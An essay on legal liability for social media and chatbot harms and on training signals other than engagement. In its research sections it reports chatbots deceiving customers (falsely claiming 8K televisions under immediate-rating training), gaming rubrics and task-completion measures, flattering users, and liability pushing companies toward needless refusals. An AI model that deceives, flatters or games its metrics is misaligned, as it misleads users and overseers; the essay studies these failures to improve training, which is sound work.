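On 25 March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a woman $6 million, half of it as punishment, with Meta to pay 70%. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) notes that the jury only had to find that her compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her depression, not that the apps had created it. The companies had pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's records, which never mentioned social media as a cause.

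The judge upheld the verdict in June, ruling that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the design claims, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta and Google plan to appeal. In April, Massachusetts' highest court had reached a similar conclusion about Section 230 in the state's case against Meta. In August, a federal appeals court let more than 3,000 other suits continue, but only because the companies had appealed too early. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the court didn't decide whether Section 230 applies.

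Meta settled with 48 states on 26 August, in the middle of another trial. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, if the court approves. The Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) lists the changes that Meta promised for young users:

- a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift
- no push notifications during school hours
- limits on features such as "like" counts
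- an independent auditor to check whether the changes work

About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying the same amount between them. If only one platform limits teenagers' time, they may move to a competitor, so this condition makes some sense, though it also saves Meta more than $5 billion if its rivals refuse.

### From feeds to chatbots

Design claims are harder to separate from speech when the product is a chatbot. Instagram can turn off autoplay without changing any posts. OpenAI can add break reminders without changing ChatGPT's answers, but making ChatGPT less sycophantic means changing what it tells people.

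Schneier writes in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that companies chose to make chatbots sycophantic and that nothing about the technology makes them so. This claim would help plaintiffs, but the evidence is more mixed. The small models that Yang and colleagues tested picked up most of their sycophancy from example answers, so some of it may be accidental. Plaintiffs would have a better case against a company over a specific decision, such as OpenAI's release of the April 2025 update after its own specialists had objected to the model's tone.

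*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.ai, after the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims continue. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas in its output. Character Technologies had not used Section 230 as a defence, according to Fortune (2025). The two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the death.

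In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence and rushed its safety tests. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its November reply to the court, it argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The parents could accept that count and still dispute OpenAI's defence, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and undermine that advice in the next message.

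State governments have mostly relied on consumer protection law instead, where the relevant statements are the company's own promises about its product rather than anything users wrote. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, citing concerns about safety. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits over similar concerns. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI made false claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They treat ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company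 manipulates users to increase engagement.

The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Texas sued OpenAI and Altman the same month. Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits, and California's courts have grouped many of these into one proceeding. None of the state allegations has reached trial.

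OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry instead of one company (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The states' examples may all predate this version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But the states doubt that the new version is less dangerous, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections didn't work as intended.

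A claim about false promises is probably easier to win than one about defective design, but it may do less for users, because a company can stop misleading people by promising less, without changing its model's replies.

### The free-speech defence

Congress could amend Section 230, but the First Amendment would still limit what courts and legislatures can punish. In its First Amendment defence, Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote, as Goldman (2025) explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. This is a good answer to the usual objection that a chatbot has no opinions and therefore no rights, because a reader can have an interest in a text whoever or whatever produced it.

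The judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" at that stage. A commentary by AEI (2025), a think tank, calls this unfortunate and warns that such a ruling would deter companies from developing these tools. The judge left the question open for later in the case, but the parties settled before she answered it.

An older case shows why the defence deserves attention. Two people became seriously ill after eating mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia, and sued its publisher. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. The court also worried about discouraging publishers from sharing information. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. A chatbot explaining mushrooms resembles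 the encyclopedia, but one that remembers a user's fears and replies late every night is harder to classify.

There is also good reason to worry about courts regulating flattery. To decide that a chatbot was wrong to support someone who left a marriage, a jury would have to decide whether leaving was wise. A law requiring chatbots to disagree more on such subjects would involve the state in people's moral and political arguments. The defence is much weaker against rules on time limits, memory settings or the age of users, because they don't require a court to judge an opinion.

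Crowell & Moring argue in a follow-up to their guide that if a reply is the company's own content, so that Section 230 doesn't apply, it should also count as the company's own expression and get First Amendment protection. They acknowledge that an August 2026 order by a federal judge in California casts doubt on whether courts will accept this argument. Even if courts do, the First Amendment isn't a complete defence, because it has never protected fraud and gives little protection to false advertising.

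### Laws already in force

Other laws set duties in advance, which apply even if nobody sues. Some regulate outputs (what people may see), while others regulate design (how the product works) or disclosure (what the company has to tell people).

| Law | Main duties apply from | What it mainly regulates | Reach over private chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | February 2024 | Design and disclosure, plus removal of illegal posts | Limited; search features fit best |
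| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | Design | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU AI Act, labelling | August 2026 | Disclosure | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | March 2025 | Outputs and design | Only some |
| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | January 2026 | Disclosure, with some limits on outputs | Companion chatbots |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | May 2026 | Outputs | No |
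| China's labelling rules | September 2025 | Disclosure | Yes |
| China's companion-AI rules | July 2026 | Design, outputs and disclosure | Human-like companions |

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their ranking creates. Lawmakers wrote it for services that store or find other people's content, so it doesn't fit a chatbot's private replies very well. ChatGPT's search feature is a closer match, and its roughly 120 million monthly EU users in 2025 far exceeded the 45 million at which the strictest duties can apply. The Act is also easier to apply to a chatbot that posts publicly. Lawfare suggests that laws about deception and systemic risk may suit Grok's replies on X better than a debate about who published them.

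The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers a system's effect as well as its purpose, so a company could still break it even if it only wanted more thumbs-up ratings. However, ordinary flattery would rarely meet the threshold of significant harm. The Act's labelling rules require chatbots to make clear that they are AI and generators to mark their output as AI-generated. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks.

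From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability will treat software as a product and allow claims for medically recognised psychological harm. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share output with each other on the service, but it left out chatbots that do neither. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

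California requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An early draft would also have made operators take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed this provision, the one that dealt most directly with optimising for engagement.

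The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or generated, after a valid request from the person shown. The Act places no duty on a generator that made the image for one private user. China's rules go furthest on design. They forbid companies from designing human-like companions with the goal of making users emotionally dependent, and require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

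Companies often check themselves, which is a recurring weakness. Belli points out that under both the AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, the company mostly chooses its own tests and even defines what counts as harmful behaviour. None of the laws in the table requires a company to publish which user reactions it trains its chatbot on.

### Would liability make replies better?

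Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe together. A good answer is worth $2 to the user and earns the company 1 cent. The answer also has a one in ten million chance of leading to a $5 million judgment against the company, an expected cost of 50 cents. The answer does more good than harm, but the company loses 49 cents on average by giving it. If nobody can sue the company for wrongly refusing to answer, its cheapest policy is to tell everyone to see a doctor.

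Platforms have the same incentive when the law punishes only one kind of mistake. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform may face a penalty for missing the removal deadline, but not for removing a lawful image in good faith. Goldman, quoted in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, expects design liability to force social media companies to rebuild their main products, and worries about the harm to online speech.

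The example leaves out two things. Refusals annoy customers, so some of them do hurt the chatbot company, probably more than wrongly deleting one person's post hurts a platform. A chatbot company can also improve the answer, whereas Facebook could only keep or remove what a user had written.

If a company is strictly liable, it has to pay for every harmful reply, however careful it was, so it will avoid risky subjects. Under a negligence standard, it has to pay only when it failed to take reasonable care, and it can protect itself by testing for sycophancy, listening to its specialists and withdrawing a bad update quickly.

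Even a negligence standard could do harm if courts require too much of chatbot companies. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI responds that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A broad duty to warn would give every chatbot company a reason to read more private conversations and report more harmless users to the police.

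In *Bouck*, Meta said that software had reviewed the fraudulent adverts, and the judge replied that Meta couldn't claim ignorance by giving the job to a machine. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the hard question of when a machine's scan counts as a company's knowledge. If every flag counted as knowledge, a company that scanned for delusions could face more liability than one that never looked. Prodigy was in roughly that position in 1995, when it faced more liability because it screened content. Internal research carries a similar risk. K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury Meta's documents about attracting children, and a cautious lawyer might advise other companies not to study the subject.

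Lawsuits are also likely to change some replies much more than others. A death or a psychotic episode can lead to a claim worth millions, so companies have strong reasons to improve how their chatbots respond to people in crisis. A woman who falls out with her sister after a chatbot took her side every evening for a month has also been harmed, but she would struggle to prove that the chatbot caused the break, and she may never think it did anything wrong.

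## Optimising for something other than engagement

A lawsuit is unlikely to help a woman who has drifted away from her sister after a month of agreeable replies from a chatbot. The company could do more for her by training the chatbot on a measure that scores those replies low even though she liked them. Social platforms have tried several alternatives to engagement, and AI companies have begun to do the same. These measures are still proxies, so companies need to limit how hard they optimise for them, as Meta did with its ceiling on reward-model win rates.

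### Asking whether it was worth it

The simplest alternative is to ask people whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. A small panel under some videos asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" once the viewer has watched 7 seconds or half of it. The panel appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond, so at most one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

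Platforms therefore train models to predict the answers people would have given. These predictions can be poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

Clicks and watch time are so plentiful that they would normally drown out the survey. Li and colleagues gave the survey its own small part of the ranking model and trained the whole model on three losses:

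Total loss = L(behaviour) + λ₁ L(survey) + λ₂ L(alignment)

The survey loss trains the small part to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones, and the alignment loss moves the main ranking towards that order. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each loss counts.

In a seven-day A/B test in two settings, "satisfied" survey answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. Li and colleagues see the extra watch time as a sign of sustained value to users, but a week is too short to show that. They had also checked the survey by confirming that satisfied viewers engaged more, so it may be least useful where satisfaction and engagement conflict.

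*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which builds on this system, reports gains in "user satisfaction", but these are all gains in engagement: return visits, viewing, likes, follows, shares and comments.

Surveys sent to random users are harder for outsiders to game than likes, but the platform can game them through the wording. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers support a decision it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a good goal, but a question chosen for that purpose is a poor way to learn what users want.

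Surveys can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But ranking by stated preference on Twitter mostly removed posts by people's political opponents. The woman with the sister would also probably say that each conversation was worth her time.

### Judging the outcome later

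A user might rate a chatbot's answer differently after seeing what happened as a result. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the outcome improves the ratings used to train a chatbot. They built an online shop where the chatbot could see each product's features but the customer could not. A customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask the chatbot which ones had it.

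Language models played the customers and raters during training. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a simulation had shown the rater whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The simulated result didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot couldn't earn a better rating by misleading the customer. The version trained on immediate ratings learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

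Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people. They scored each decision at 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
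| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that measured only immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference between a chatbot that misled customers and one that helped them.

Participants learned the outcome in the same session, so the study can't show whether the benefit lasted. A simulation can also look up correct answers about a shop, but not about whether a woman should call her sister. A language model asked to guess might repeat the chatbot's mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation at least don't reward the chatbot for deceiving, because its own words don't affect them. They are right, but an inaccurate simulation could still reward bad advice given honestly.

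Companies can also wait to see what users actually do. Pinterest used people's later returns to content as a signal for its recommendations, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports better long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. This signal still measures engagement, just at a later point, and a company can game it too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it used to.

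### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking promotes items that people approve of across a divide. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) defines its most common form as ranking by the approval of groups that would normally disagree. Suppose 80% of the people who rate notes on a post lean left and 20% lean right:

| Note | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval overall | Approval in the less keen group |
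|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Ordinary voting puts note A first because most voters are on the left. A simple bridging rule ranks each note by its support in the group that likes it least, which puts note B first.

Community Notes on X does this without sorting people into groups. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original name, describes an algorithm that infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings. In its simplest form, it predicts each rating like this:

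Predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating and i(rater) is how generous the rater is. The two f values are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is large when they match. The remaining term, i(note), is the helpfulness that shared politics can't explain, and it must be high for the note to appear. If the left has a viewpoint of 1 and the right −1, and μ and i(rater) are zero, note A gets 0.6 and note B gets 0.7. Adding more left-wing raters doesn't change this.

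*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) supports using this method to choose corrections. It argues that a correction works only if the people who believed the false claim accept it, and that approval from both sides is a sign that they might. Some evidence also supports using the method on ordinary posts. In a 2020 Facebook study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, comments that drew a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that users have also rated such comments on civic topics as better for the community.

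But a true statement will score badly if one side refuses to accept it, and a bland one may score well. People could also game the system by voting with their opponents for months so that it misjudges their viewpoint, then voting to approve their own side's notes.

A private reply has no divided audience, but a chatbot company could simulate one during training. One rater could judge a conversation from the woman's point of view and another from her sister's, and the company could reward replies that both found fair, although both raters would still have only the woman's account.

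### Experts, written principles and finished tasks

Companies can also ask experts to define a good reply. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on rubrics for judging long conversations. A language model can apply such a rubric, or a set of written principles, to far more replies than people could read. The developer can then use the scores as a test or as a reward in training.

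The result depends on how the rubric is worded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a rubric for "social harmony" rewarded a model for not correcting users who were wrong. Experts also disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did in more than a fifth of their judgements of GPT-5. A model can learn to satisfy a rubric without helping the user, for example by recommending a therapist in every reply and then agreeing with whatever the user said.

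Task completion takes less judgement to measure. A program can check whether code runs or a booking exists, and OpenAI says it cares most about whether people leave having done what they came for. But models can game this measure as well. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model that couldn't complete bookings learned to talk people out of them. Training on checkable answers doesn't stop flattery either, since Yang and colleagues found the largest late rise in sycophancy after such training. Sometimes the task itself is the problem, as when the woman asks for help with a furious letter to her sister.

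### What quality costs a platform

If these measures reduce engagement, a company has to decide how much engagement it will give up. Several platforms kept a comparison group long enough to measure the effect on engagement, and Sigerson and colleagues collected the results.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
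| Facebook removed some quality scores from a group's ranking | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

In all three cases, the version with better content looked worse in a short test and won in the long run.

Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that such reversals are rare and that published work exaggerates them because they are interesting. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests, but two months would have been too short to catch any of the reversals in the table. The experts also named content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, so short tests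 are less reliable for changes that affect it.

On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size along a smooth exponential curve, a one-week test captures only about 15% of it.

However, some improvements reduce engagement. When Pinterest made its recommendations more varied, clicks and saves fell by more than 1%, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* doesn't report a later recovery.

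Even where higher quality produced a lasting gain, the gain was in use of the product, and improvements in people's lives are much harder to show. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after its "meaningful social interactions" change and found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little for most experiments to detect.

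Chatbot companies could run the same kind of long test. OpenAI, for example, could give a random group of users a less sycophantic model for a year and measure whether they left, stayed or came back more often.

### The proposal for a well-being mode

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to go further and offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in to this mode and could pick the chatbot's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

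They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a love interest has lost interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after several weeks of it the person may have put off facing the truth. No single reply was wrong, so the training signal has to cover the whole conversation or longer. Anderson and colleagues suggest three signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

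- scoring each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view
- training a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out
- following up with volunteers days or weeks later, and favouring the conversations that led to less regret

The cheapest measure is also the easiest to game. A chatbot could ask "How might she see it?" in every reply and score well without changing anyone's mind.

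Their evidence is stronger on the problem than on the solution. They cite the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy and a study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being didn't improve. But they didn't build or test the coach mode, so nobody knows yet whether it would do better.

A coach that users have to ask for might also reach few of the people who need it, because those who most enjoy agreement are probably the least likely to ask. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document reporting that only 0.72% of people hid "like" counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

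A company that made the mode the default would reach more people but would also be deciding what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues would let users overrule the chatbot or switch the mode off, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. These options answer the worry about coercion fairly well, but the company would still decide which outcomes count as well-being. Someone who leaves a marriage may be unhappy and regretful a month later and still have been right to leave.

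Training on immediate approval isn't neutral either, because it also favours one idea of what people want. Anderson and colleagues therefore want companies to publish what each mode optimises for. This seems the most useful part of the proposal, since it would help people whichever mode they chose.

### Letting adults choose flattery

Some adults will choose a chatbot that acts as if it adores them, and there is a good case for letting them. People read romances and watch soap operas without having to prove that doing so improves their lives. A man who spends an evening with a flattering fictional character may fully understand that it is fictional, and he knows far more about his own life than a company does. Some people said they had lost a friend when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less warm model.

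The case for offering a character that flatters users for fun depends on users knowing what they chose. Such a character becomes dangerous if a user asks it about chest pain, so companies should keep entertainment separate from advice. Users should also be able to leave without the character pressuring them to stay.

Vecchione and colleagues describe continued use as a constrained choice, because many of the people they interviewed worried about relying on chatbots but had no good alternative. One participant said they wished they had a person to talk to. A company shouldn't treat these users' return visits as proof that it is serving them well.

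### What companies say and what pays them

Meta is the most open about wanting engagement, which Nie and colleagues made the explicit goal for the company's AI characters. Anthropic takes the opposite position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 and uses in training. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and not to encourage reliance that isn't in someone's real interest. But a company can publish a document about how its AI should behave and still judge its product teams by growth.

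OpenAI stands somewhere between them. Its advertising principles, reprinted in Campaign Asia's *OpenAI announces plans for ads in ChatGPT*, state "We do not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also promises that adverts won't influence answers. The statement about time spent doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI tracks, and a 2025 staff memo set a goal of 5% more daily users. OpenAI could keep its word about time spent and still reward a model for bringing people back. Its promise to let behaviour problems block a launch is a better safeguard, if OpenAI keeps it when a launch is profitable.

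The way people pay affects how much a company gains from extra use. In this example, answering a message costs the company 0.2 cents. A subscription costs $20 a month, adverts appear after one message in ten and earn 6 cents each, and the usage fee is 1 cent per message.

| How the company earns money | Monthly profit from 300 messages | Monthly profit from 600 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $19.40 | $18.80 |
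| Adverts | $1.20 | $2.40 |
| Usage fees | $2.40 | $4.80 |

A subscriber who sends more messages is slightly less profitable, so the company has no direct reason to prolong the conversation. But it wants the subscriber to renew, and people may renew out of attachment to the chatbot as well as because it is useful. If the company charges by usage or shows adverts, it earns more from longer conversations. Customers charged by usage see a bill that might prompt them to stop, but users who see adverts pay nothing extra.

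EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost* reports that OpenAI initially charged $60 per thousand views, or six cents a view, and then planned to charge for some adverts by the click. Charging by the click gives OpenAI less reason to encourage long conversations but a new reason to steer them towards things people buy.

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly since it began in February 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives the rate for early December, but that was after the Cyber Monday sales, so the $2 billion rate from before the holidays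 is probably a better guide.

OpenAI has taken a real step to protect its answers. The system that selects adverts reads the context of the conversation but runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This makes it hard for an advertiser to change a particular reply, but OpenAI could still run an A/B test and choose the version of the model that earns more from adverts. The protection would be stronger if OpenAI also ruled out using advertising revenue to choose between versions.

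In March 2026, less than two months after the adverts began, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of users' trust. This is too early to be reassuring. Sigerson and colleagues report that when the music service Pandora varied its adverts in a 21-month experiment, the effects after one year could be more than double those after two months. OpenAI could show no adverts to a random group of free users for at least a year, then compare their trust in ChatGPT, and the replies they received, with everyone else's.
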